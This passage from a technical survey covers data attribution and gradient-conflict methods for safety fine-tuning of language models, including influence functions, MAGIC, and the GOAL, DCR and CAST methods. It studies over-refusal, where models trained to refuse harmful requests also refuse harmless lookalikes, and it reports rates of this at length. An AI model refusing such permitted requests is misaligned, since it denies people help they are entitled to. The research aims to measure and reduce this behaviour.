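Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum. Damping keeps the estimate close to the current parameters, while retraining has no such constraint. Training usually stops before the minimum, so retraining also shows the effect of training for longer. The other two parts, from the linear approximation and the approximate inversion of the curvature matrix, were at least ten times smaller than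 these three for most networks.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions answer a different question fairly accurately. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function: the parameters that minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j(\theta,\theta^s) + \varepsilon L_s(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta^s$ is the trained model, and $D_j$ measures how far the predictions on training example $j$ have moved from that model's predictions. The objective changes the trained model's loss on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters almost the same. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the same point about the damped Gauss–Newton formula, which gives the exact influence for this objective. This influence is useful to a developer making a small edit to a finished model, but one who plans to drop some safety examples and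 train again needs to know the effect of retraining, which may differ.

### Tests on large language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several methods on a safety problem. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with 230 harmless instructions. The model's attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 90%. Training on harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.5%, so the harmful examples, as a group, had clearly caused the damage. They then checked, for each harmful answer in a test set, whether the highest-scoring training example was harmful.

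| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inner product | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| DataInf (approximate inverse curvature) | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Similarity of internal activations | 97.7% | 96.0% |

Choosing at random would be right 8% of the time. The inner product did so much worse than chance on Llama that it was probably biased towards certain harmless examples, perhaps ones with long gradients. Comparing the model's internal activations on the two texts worked far better for the single top example, but the top 20 examples in that ranking included only 51% of the harmful ones for Llama and 16% for Mistral.

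A method can do well on this test by finding similar text, which is not enough to detect conflict. A harmful request with a refusal and a similar but harmless request with a helpful answer could have very similar activations, even if the model does worse on the second after training on the first. Activation similarity could suggest which pairs to examine, but it does not show whether training on one example helps or harms the other.

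Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test. They searched the training data for every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and trained one model with the sentences they found and one without them. They kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then checked whether attribution methods could find the sentences. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and up to 5.6 billion training tokens.

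To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. K-FAC worked best for all four grammatical constructions, and cosines of plain gradients were always the weakest. For one construction, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property, but for reflexives such as "himself", none of these methods exceeded 30%. BM25, an old search method that matches words, reached 100% on reflexives. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that in earlier work, BM25 also beat gradient methods on some benchmarks and lost to them on others.

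Facts were harder, with at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioning both parts of the fact, such as a city and its country. Many mentioned only one, and some were fragments such as a place name with a date. Sindlinger and colleagues think that dividing by gradient length gave these short texts too much weight, so this usual remedy for one length bias may have introduced another. A model can still learn something relevant from a sentence without the property, so not every apparent miss is an error.

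### Nearly exact attribution

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximations by differentiating through the training run itself. The method saves the details of the run, then works backwards from the final loss through every optimizer step, including Adam's running averages, to compute the exact slope of that loss with respect to each training example's weight. It doesn't require inverting a matrix or a model trained to a minimum of its loss, but training has to respond smoothly to small changes in those example weights.

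To test MAGIC, researchers removed random 1% subsets of the instruction data for Gemma-2B, which they trained with LoRA, and predicted the retrained models' losses on MMLU questions. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses correctly, which makes it more suitable for comparing task examples. Its accuracy fell when they removed as much as 20% of the data, because its prediction is still linear in the example weights. Each test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) compresses the same calculation and produces a matrix of every training example's influence on every test example.

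Longer training is a problem even for this method. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) used MAGIC on small models that learned arithmetic from scratch. For a model with 86 million parameters, the values in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each of 30,518 steps. Over the whole run, this compounded to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance with the 12 subsets tested.

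MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. In a 152-million-parameter model, its LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 for four 100-step stretches, while plain inner products from one checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the same subsets. This is strong evidence against using a single inner product to decide which training examples to remove, even for a run of only 100 steps. It is compatible with the accurate one-step predictions that Garima and colleagues found, because here later steps could amplify or undo the initial effect.

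Safety fine-tuning starts from a trained model and is often short, so it is closer to the Gemma experiment than to training from scratch. But Lee and colleagues also found that when they changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same pieces of training text had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. MAGIC predicts what would have happened in one particular run, with the same data order and starting point. A developer who removes the examples with the worst scores and then retrains with a new seed may get no benefit.

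Patterns across types of training data were more stable. In several runs, worked arithmetic examples were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful texts as in the data overall. Their average score was close to zero because the two effects cancelled. When Lee and colleagues removed all of them for eight passes over the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing the same amount of random data. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, which probably increased the effect. Developers therefore can't assume that a whole category of examples is safe to remove because its average score is near zero.

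### Influence on preference data

Researchers have also used these methods to clean preference data. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B as a reward model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and estimated how each pair affected the loss on 100 validation pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs that they estimated to be most harmful using influence functions raised accuracy on 1,000 test pairs by 1.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Removing the worst pairs by plain gradient similarity did about as well as removing pairs at random.

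Gradient similarity was better at identifying helpful examples. Removing the 30% it ranked best lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, whereas removing the 30% that influence functions ranked best left it at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more around harmful examples. That is possible, but the two methods largely agreed on which examples were worst, so it is odd that removing those examples gave different results. The experiment also used a single small dataset, and the reward model never saw the texts being summarized.

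Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that the highest-scoring data may not be the best. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B by DPO on 5,000 preference pairs and scored each pair against 3,000 validation pairs. They call the score an influence function, but they set the curvature matrix to the identity, which makes it a plain inner product. They then divided the pairs into three equal groups and continued training on each group separately.

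Training on the lowest-scoring group raised the loss on new pairs. Training on the middle group lowered it steadily, while training on the highest-scoring group lowered it at first and then raised it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and their "truncated influence function" keeps only the middle scores. Long steps could also contribute, because pairs with large inner products tend to have long gradients and so may move the model further, into the region where the linear prediction fails.

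The paper also reports a score that is much faster to compute. It trains a copy of the model on the validation data and measures how much the loss on each training pair falls. On Qwen3-0.6B, this drop correlated at 0.77 with the inner product. Once the copy was trained, computing this score and a second fast one took two minutes, compared with more than three hours for the inner products. A developer could find tasks at risk the same way, by training a copy briefly on the safety data and measuring the loss on each maths problem before and after. The result would include the effects of curvature, Adam and many steps. A gradient-based score should outperform this simple test, or at least add information to it.

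*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that attribution can find bad labels. The researchers changed about 7% of the labels in 15,000 comparisons so that the longer answer won, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. They scored each comparison by its influence on a validation set in which the preferred answers were short and helpful. A randomly chosen altered label scored as more harmful than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time. For labels altered to favour flattering answers, the figure was 71%. Other statistical detectors reached about 60%.

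The method also worked on the original data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. But 38 of the suspicious labels were correct, so a developer should review such a list before deleting anything. Performance fell to 62% when the validation set came from a different dataset. Similarly, in safety training, a small set of maths problems would be a poor guide to which refusals harm programming.

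### Attribution from safety examples to task examples

The matrix of conflict scores already has a signed number for each pairing of a safety example with a task example. Attribution adds an estimate of how much of each effect remains after further training. For the two-parameter example, the table gives the plain inner product followed by the influence score in brackets, assuming that $s_1$ and $s_2$ belong to a larger training set whose loss has second derivatives of 40 and 1.

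| Safety example | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | −1.0 (1.93) | 3.5 (0.58) | 2.7 (2.99) |
| $s_2$ | −3.0 (−2.03) | 0.5 (−0.48) | −3.1 (−3.00) |

The inner products suggest that both safety examples harm a. The influence scores suggest that only $s_2$ harms a after long training, and that it also harms b. A developer could compute the same kind of score for $s_2$ on a set of harmful requests to estimate how much it contributes to safety. If it contributes little, it is a good example to remove, but if it contributes a lot, rewriting it might be better.

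Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried something similar for refusals. They built a simple model that predicts when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct will refuse from 75 features of its internal activity, then estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the simple model. Half the examples were refusals of harmful requests and half were helpful answers to harmless ones. Many examples affected features unrelated to their apparent purpose. Retraining without the examples whose main effect was on such features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all 200. However, the reasons those examples mattered are uncertain, because the simple model was right for only 69.6% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless requests, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

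MAGIC's nearly exact attribution takes three to five training runs per problem, so covering the 500 problems of MATH500 one by one would take at least 1,500 runs. However, MAGIC can attribute the average loss on a group of problems with the same compute as for a single problem. After a safety run, a developer could collect the problems that the model can no longer solve, attribute their average loss to the safety examples, and retrain without the examples that raised it most. The retraining should use several seeds, because the ranking of examples may hold only for the original run.

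## Harmless requests that get refused

A per-example score suits over-refusal better than it suits the other side effects of safety training, because a researcher can write down both the helpful answer to a harmless request and the refusal that might replace it, compute a gradient for each, and later check whether the model answers or refuses. Lu et al. and Chen et al. traced over-refusal to gradients and then tried to remove the cause. Neither group tested whether gradients can predict which harmless requests a model will refuse.

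### Refusals that rise together

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but the training also made the models refuse more than 20% of lookalikes (harmless requests worded like harmful ones). Refusals of harmful requests and of lookalikes rose together during training. In the smallest model, the total probability of common refusal phrases reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. This probability barely changed in the two larger models.

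To explain the link, the researchers took 25 harmful requests and 25 lookalikes from XSTest, a hand-written test for over-refusal, and 25 ordinary requests. Throughout training, they computed the neural tangent kernel between these prompts, the factor in Ren and Sutherland's decomposition that measures how far training on one prompt carries over to another. They summarized each kernel by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), relative to the kernel of one prompt with itself:

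$$\frac{\lVert K(x',x)\rVert_F}{\lVert K(x',x')\rVert_F}.$$

Because the average for harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes stayed high, Lu and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning never teaches the model to treat the two differently, so when it learns to refuse the harmful requests, it also learns to refuse the lookalikes.

This is plausible, but the norm can't establish it because a norm has no sign. The ratio also depends on gradient length. A prompt whose logits respond strongly to small parameter changes tends to have a large kernel with every other prompt, regardless of topic. That might explain an odd result in the same data, where lookalikes appeared more similar to ordinary requests than ordinary requests were to each other. Lu and colleagues suspect a flaw left over from pre-training.

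The measurement also covers only the first token of the answer. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that the loss on this token captures much of the structure of refusal training, though later tokens may add more. Even a three-token opening is an imperfect predictor of whether a model will refuse. Habibi and colleagues used the log-probability of "I can't" to measure how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was to refuse. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals in their data, but its log-probability was higher for a randomly chosen refused prompt than for a randomly chosen answered one only 76% of the time.

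### Comparing two answers to one request

A signed conflict score can also miss over-refusal if it looks only at the helpful answer. In terms of log-probability, the Taylor formula becomes

$$\Delta \log p(y \mid x_i) \approx \eta\,\langle g_i^{\,y}, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle,$$

where $g_i^{\,y}$ is the gradient of the loss on answer $y$ to request $x_i$. Suppose that the inner product is +0.3 for the helpful answer and +0.8 for a refusal. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step raises the log-probability of the helpful answer by 0.03 and that of the refusal by 0.08. A sign test on the helpful answer finds no conflict, because the step makes that answer more likely. But the refusal gains 0.05 on it.

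The helpful answer and the refusal can both become more likely because the model has many other possible answers, which lose probability. In the earlier toy case, "Sorry" and "Sure" were the only answers, so one could rise only if the other fell. Suppose the helpful answer starts at a probability of 0.30 and the refusal at 0.20, and the inner products stay fixed. The helpful answer becomes more likely at every step, but the refusal rises faster, and on the ninth step the refusal (0.41) becomes more likely than the helpful answer (0.39).

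A useful score therefore compares the two answers. Chen and colleagues define a refusal margin,

$$m_i = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x_i) - \log p(\text{helpful} \mid x_i),$$

and show that a small safety step changes it by

$$\Delta m_i \approx \eta\,\langle g_i^{\text{ref}} - g_i^{\text{help}},\; g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

A positive value means harm here, unlike in the ordinary conflict score. The subtraction cancels whatever the two gradients share, but it does not correct for the difference in length between a short refusal and a long helpful answer. The result also depends on which refusal the researcher writes.

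### The refusal subspace

Chen and colleagues went on to ask which part of the safety gradient moves this margin. They computed the gradients of 200 harmful requests paired with refusals and stacked them into a matrix, one gradient per row. A singular value decomposition of the matrix gives a list of perpendicular directions, starting with the one that accounts for most of the gradients' total squared length. They kept the first ten and called the space these span the refusal subspace. If $P$ is the matrix that extracts the part of a vector inside this subspace, the two-answer score splits into

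$$\underbrace{\langle P(g_i^{\text{ref}} - g_i^{\text{help}}),\, P g_{\text{safe}}\rangle}_{A_i} + \underbrace{\langle (I-P)(g_i^{\text{ref}} - g_i^{\text{help}}),\, (I-P) g_{\text{safe}}\rangle}_{R_i}.$$

If $A_i$ is larger than the absolute value of $R_i$, the sum is positive, and a small enough step pushes the request towards refusal.

They checked this condition on 200 new lookalikes in Gemma-7B-it, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, after each of five passes over the training data. The ten directions contained 82% to 89% of the squared length of the average harmful-request gradient, and the condition held for 70% to 84% of the lookalikes. These shares did not decline during training, even though the data included helpful answers to other lookalikes. So for most lookalikes, the harmful-request gradient has a stronger effect on the refusal than on the helpful answer throughout training.

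The gradients show this concentration in a few directions partly because the wording of refusals hardly varies. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat by pairing 200 harmless prompts with the same 200 refusals they had used for harmful requests. The table shows how much of each group's squared gradient length lies along its own top ten directions, before and after subtracting the group's mean gradient.

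| Prompts and answers | Top ten directions | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Harmless, the same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Harmless, helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

Replacing helpful answers with refusals raised the share by 28 points when the prompts were harmless. Using harmful prompts as well raised it by another 21 points. More than half of the difference between the first and last rows therefore comes from training on refusals, regardless of the request.

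An experiment that didn't measure gradients suggests that this shared wording affects behaviour. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, with or without the stock sentence. Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of XSTest lookalikes when trained without the stock sentence, up from 39% with it. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

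The stock sentence seems to do harm partly because it is the same every time. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation instead, the model answered only 44% of the lookalikes, even though the phrase is not a refusal. With 15 different refusal sentences, it answered 55%. In another test, they added the stock sentence only to training answers about requests containing "shoot". Compliance with harmless "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with harmless "kill", "steal" and "drug" requests hardly changed. A developer might get much of the benefit of a gradient method by removing the stock sentence from the training data.

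### Predicted and actual changes

Chen and colleagues also tested how well the two-answer score predicts changes in the refusal margin. At each checkpoint, they took one step along the average harmful-request gradient, measured the change in every lookalike's refusal margin, and then restored the model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.37 for Gemma, 0.24 for Llama-2-7B and 0.35 for Llama-2-13B.

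These correlations are surprisingly low, since the Taylor formula should work best for a single small step of plain gradient descent, and it was very accurate in Garima and colleagues' small image network. Rounding may be one reason. Chen and colleagues trained in 16-bit precision with learning rates of 0.000175 or less, so one step could easily change a log-probability by less than the rounding error. Repeating the test in 32-bit precision would show whether rounding is responsible. For now, the two-answer score is well derived, but there is only weak evidence that it ranks individual requests correctly, even one step ahead.

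### Pushing the two kinds of request apart

Lu and colleagues tried to lower the kernel similarity before ordinary safety training. Their method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), uses 500 harmful requests and the 250 lookalikes from XSTest, without any target answers. A contrastive loss at a middle layer pulls together the model's activations for requests of the same kind and pushes apart those for harmful requests and lookalikes, while the later layers stay frozen.

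The table shows results for the two larger models, in percent. OR-Bench is a set of 1,319 lookalikes not used in training. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred a model's answers to those of the model with ordinary safety training.

| Model and training | OR-Bench answered | Safe responses | MMLU | OpenBookQA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 34 | 95 | 71 | 47 | 50.0 |
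| Qwen2.5-7B, lookalikes added | 53 | 95 | 72 | 47 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DCR | 71 | 94 | 70 | 44 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 59 | 93 | 61 | 45 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, lookalikes added | 59 | 91 | 60 | 45 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, DCR | 85 | 91 | 59 | 39 | 46.0 |

DCR reduced over-refusal far more than adding XSTest lookalikes to the ordinary training data did, with little loss of safety. But it also lowered capability somewhat, which added to another part of the alignment tax. Llama-3-8B scored six points lower on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and the judge rated both models' answers less favorably. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored 44.1% on MMLU after DCR, compared with 47.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

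The kernel similarity between harmful requests and lookalikes fell after the contrastive stage, but the 25 lookalikes measured came from XSTest, and DCR had trained on all of XSTest's lookalikes. Nobody has shown that similarity also falls for the OR-Bench requests, where refusals dropped. The paper's proof that separating activations must shrink the kernel doesn't show this either, because it requires the product of two gradients' lengths to be no larger than their inner product, when in general it is at least as large. DCR clearly reduces over-refusal, but there is little evidence that it does so by reducing kernel similarity.

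### Projecting the helpful gradients

Chen and colleagues changed the gradients of the lookalikes and left those of the harmful requests unchanged. They trained on 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 100 lookalikes with helpful answers. Their method, GOAL (Gradient Orthogonalization with Contrastive Learning), removes from each lookalike's gradient the part that lies in the refusal subspace, replacing $g_i^{\text{help}}$ with $(I-P)\,g_i^{\text{help}}$. It also applies a contrastive loss like the one in DCR to the last layer.

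Weakening the gradients that teach the model to be helpful can reduce refusals of harmless requests, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the refusal subspace is a single direction, with a safety gradient of length 1 along it. The helpful gradient then has a component of 0.3 in that direction, and the refusal gradient has a component of 0.8. During a step on the helpful answer, the 0.3 component raises the log-probability of the helpful answer by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009 and that of the refusal by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.024. Removing this component helps the model because it raises the log-probability of the refusal by 0.015 more than that of the helpful answer.

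The corresponding condition for the full subspace held for 70% to 76% of held-out lookalikes. GOAL's projection removes a side effect of training on helpful answers, but it does not change the safety step itself, which still favours refusal by 0.05 in this example. The two-answer score measures this pull towards refusal.

The next table shows the percentage of lookalikes answered, averaged over five tests. It includes versions of GOAL with only one of its two parts.

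| Training | Gemma-7B-it | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 61.9 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| With projection only | 82.8 | 87.4 | 86.8 |
| With contrastive loss only | 80.6 | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| GOAL (both) | 85.7 | 90.9 | 89.7 |

For the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, including the 100 helpful answers to lookalikes. On their own, projection added 1.9 and 2.9 points and the contrastive loss added about one. Together they added more than the sum of their separate gains, so the full improvement can't be attributed to either one. For Gemma, projection made a larger difference of 6.8 points.

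GOAL's models responded safely to at least 98.6% of 516 harmful requests. Their MMLU scores stayed within 0.1 points of the original models', and no general test score fell by more than 0.71 points. Human reviewers, who did not know which model had written each answer, found that Llama-2-7B refused 10.0% of 200 lookalikes with GOAL and 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. The newer Qwen3-8B had less room to improve because it already answered 92.7% of lookalikes before this training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 93.8% and GOAL to 95.3%.

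Two comparisons on Llama-2-7B support the gradient account. PCGrad, which changes gradients only when their inner product is negative, averaged 85.2%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning, as expected if the harm mostly occurs without negative inner products. Halving the weight of the harmful examples gave 87.5%, about the same as projection alone, but safe responses dropped to 87.8%, compared with 98.1% for projection. Unlike in the multi-task experiments, simple reweighting did not match a gradient method here. However, Chen and colleagues did not try raising the weight of the lookalikes, which would be the more obvious weight to tune.

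A third comparison is evidence against the account, or at least against the precision of the ablation. As a control, the researchers removed ten random directions from the lookalike gradients instead of the ten refusal directions. The layers they trained probably contain more than a million adjustable parameters, so ten random directions should hold less than a hundred-thousandth of a gradient's squared length, and removing them should change almost nothing. Instead, the average fell from 85.5% to 81.1%, a drop more than twice as large as the gain from removing the refusal directions. Unless the random directions came from a much smaller space, something else differed between these runs. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison of GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning over five random seeds, and the scores varied by less than a point on most tests, but they report no such repeats for the compliance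 rates of the single-part versions.

### Finding the requests by meaning

Both methods start from lists of lookalikes that other researchers had already collected. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, instead generate lookalikes from the safety data, without using gradients. They ask GPT-4o to remove only what makes each training request harmful. For example, a question about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents becomes one about how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. They call the harmless remainder a refusal trigger, because safety training has paired its wording with a refusal.

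Models do refuse these requests after training. Xue and colleagues took a version of Llama-3-8B from which other developers had removed most refusals, and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions. Its refusal rate on the triggers rose from 3.6% to 71.4%. When GPT-4o rewrote each trigger at three increasing distances from the original, the model refused 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% of the rewrites. In a separate test on ordinary conversational requests, those that a fine-tuned Llama-2 refused had internal activations closer to those of the triggers than the ones it answered. This test compared group averages, so it doesn't show how well closeness predicts whether the model will refuse a particular request.

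The remedy is to add the triggers to the training data, paired with helpful answers. The table compares 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, for the same Llama-3 model. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Maths problems, refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
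| Database queries, refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Hard lookalikes, refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests, answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

A few well-matched examples did far more than many unrelated ones, though they reduced safety somewhat. But the Alpaca condition is an unusually weak baseline. Lu and colleagues also mixed refusals with about 20,000 Alpaca instructions, and their Llama-3-8B refused only 41% of the OR-Bench lookalikes. The maths result is still a useful warning. Over-refusal usually doesn't affect maths scores, but here a maths benchmark would have shown a collapse unrelated to reasoning.

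The remedy also depends on how close the rewrites are to the harmful training data. When Xue and colleagues trained on the more distant rewrites instead, refusals of conversational requests rose from 21.1% to between 54% and 61%, while the share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 8.0% to about 4%.

The main practical advantage of triggers is that they supply the requests, whereas a gradient score can only rank requests that someone has already written, along with two answers to each. Saving compute matters less, since Chen and colleagues needed only 2.2 minutes on one GPU to extract the refusal subspace, compared with 9.5 minutes for the fine-tuning itself. Developers can also find such requests by trial and error. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models invent lookalikes and kept those that at least one of a group of models refused, which produced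 about 16,000 prompts. This method finds requests that existing models refuse, but a developer about to start safety training wants to know what the next model will refuse.

The two approaches could be combined by using the triggers as candidates and ranking them by the two-answer score. The score would be worth adding only if it were better than similarity of wording or activations at predicting which triggers the finished model refuses. None of these papers makes that comparison.

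## Lost knowledge and reasoning: conflict measured in attention heads

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether conflict measured before safety training predicts how much knowledge and reasoning ability a model loses. They measured the conflict in each attention head, trained different groups of heads for safety, and compared how much capability each version lost. Their method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), trains only the heads with low conflict scores.

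### What an attention head does

Each layer of a language model has two stages. The attention stage moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward stage then processes each position separately. The attention stage contains many heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the model's internal vector for every token by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. At token $t$, the head gives each token $s$ up to that point the weight

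$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query, and adds up the values in proportion to these weights. The query matrix therefore affects which tokens the head draws on, and the value matrix affects what it takes from them. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

Researchers find out what an attention head contributes by switching it off and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that switching off the heads most important for reasoning damaged reasoning but had almost no effect on refusals. If the two abilities depend on different heads, a developer might be able to train a model to refuse without disturbing the heads it uses for reasoning.

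### A conflict score for each head

Cai and colleagues used 500 questions from MMLU and 500 harmful requests. For each head $h$, they computed the average gradient of the task loss and the average gradient of the safety loss, using only that head's parameters. The first part of the score is a rescaled cosine:

$$O(h) = \frac{1-\cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{task}}(h)\big)}{2}.$$

It is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite.

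A head can have conflicting gradients and still matter little to the model, so the second part measures importance. Cai and colleagues switched off each head and recorded how much the accuracy on MMLU questions and the refusal rate on harmful requests changed, in either direction. They converted each change to a percentile rank between 0 and 1 among all the heads, $R_{\text{task}}$ and $R_{\text{safe}}$, and combined everything as

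$$S(h) = \exp\big(R_{\text{task}}(h) - R_{\text{safe}}(h)\big), \qquad C(h) = O(h)\,S(h).$$

Three made-up heads show how the product behaves.

| Head | Cosine | Task rank | Safety rank | $O$ | $S$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 1.09 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 1.82 | 0.73 |

Head 3 scores more than twice as high as head 2, even though head 3's gradients agree and a small safety step on it should help the task. A high combined score therefore doesn't always mean that the gradients conflict. Cai and colleagues intend the score to rank heads by risk, not to predict the size of a loss.

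The experiments also seem to have used a slightly different formula for $S$ than the published one. Two sets of percentile ranks have the same average (apart from ties), so $S$ should be below 1 for many heads. But when Cai and colleagues sorted Llama's heads by $S$ into four equal groups, the group averages were 2.38, 1.86, 1.45 and 1.13. The exponential of a single percentile rank would give averages of 2.41, 1.87, 1.46 and 1.14, so they probably used one rank, perhaps the rank of the difference between the two effects.

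The gradients show only moderate conflict. The average cosine was −0.26 in the quarter of Llama's heads with the most opposed gradients and +0.34 in the quarter with the least opposed. For Qwen, the averages were −0.14 and +0.18. The average over all heads was slightly above zero in each of the three models tested, so that average alone doesn't show that some heads conflict.

### Training one quarter of the heads at a time

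Cai and colleagues sorted the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-v0.2 by combined score and divided them into four equal groups. They then trained one group at a time and froze the other heads. Every run used LoRA on the query matrices and made one pass over the same 10,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. Since the groups were the same size, a difference between the runs should reflect which heads were trained. For comparison, they also trained all the heads and a random quarter of them in separate runs.

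The table gives percentages. Capability is the average accuracy on MMLU, the common-sense test CSQA and two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH. Safety is the share of harmful requests that the model resisted, averaged over three tests.

| Model and heads trained | MMLU | GSM8K | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 59.4 | 87.4 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama, all | 46.3 | 20.8 | 36.8 | 90.6 |
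| Llama, random quarter | 52.6 | 75.7 | 57.8 | 94.4 |
| Llama, highest scores | 48.5 | 68.8 | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama, lowest scores | 55.7 | 77.2 | 61.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen, none | 68.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen, all | 67.8 | 24.2 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| Qwen, random quarter | 67.4 | 71.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
| Qwen, highest scores | 65.7 | 36.2 | 54.8 | 77.3 |
| Qwen, lowest scores | 68.3 | 83.8 | 73.3 | 81.5 |
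| Mistral, none | 47.0 | 27.8 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| Mistral, all | 38.5 | 11.6 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Mistral, random quarter | 43.4 | 19.4 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| Mistral, highest scores | 27.8 | 19.0 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Mistral, lowest scores | 47.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

In every model, training the low-scoring heads preserved more capability than training the high-scoring ones. The gap was 5 points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 13 for Mistral. Llama and Qwen also ended up slightly safer with the low-scoring heads, while Mistral ended up 5 points less safe.

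Most of the improvement over training all the heads came from training fewer of them. For Llama, training a random quarter of the heads preserved 21 points more capability than training all of them, and choosing the low-scoring quarter added another 3.5 points. For Qwen, the gains were 20.6 and 2.8 points. Training a random quarter also left Qwen and Mistral less safe than training every head did, so some of the preserved capability came from weaker safety training.

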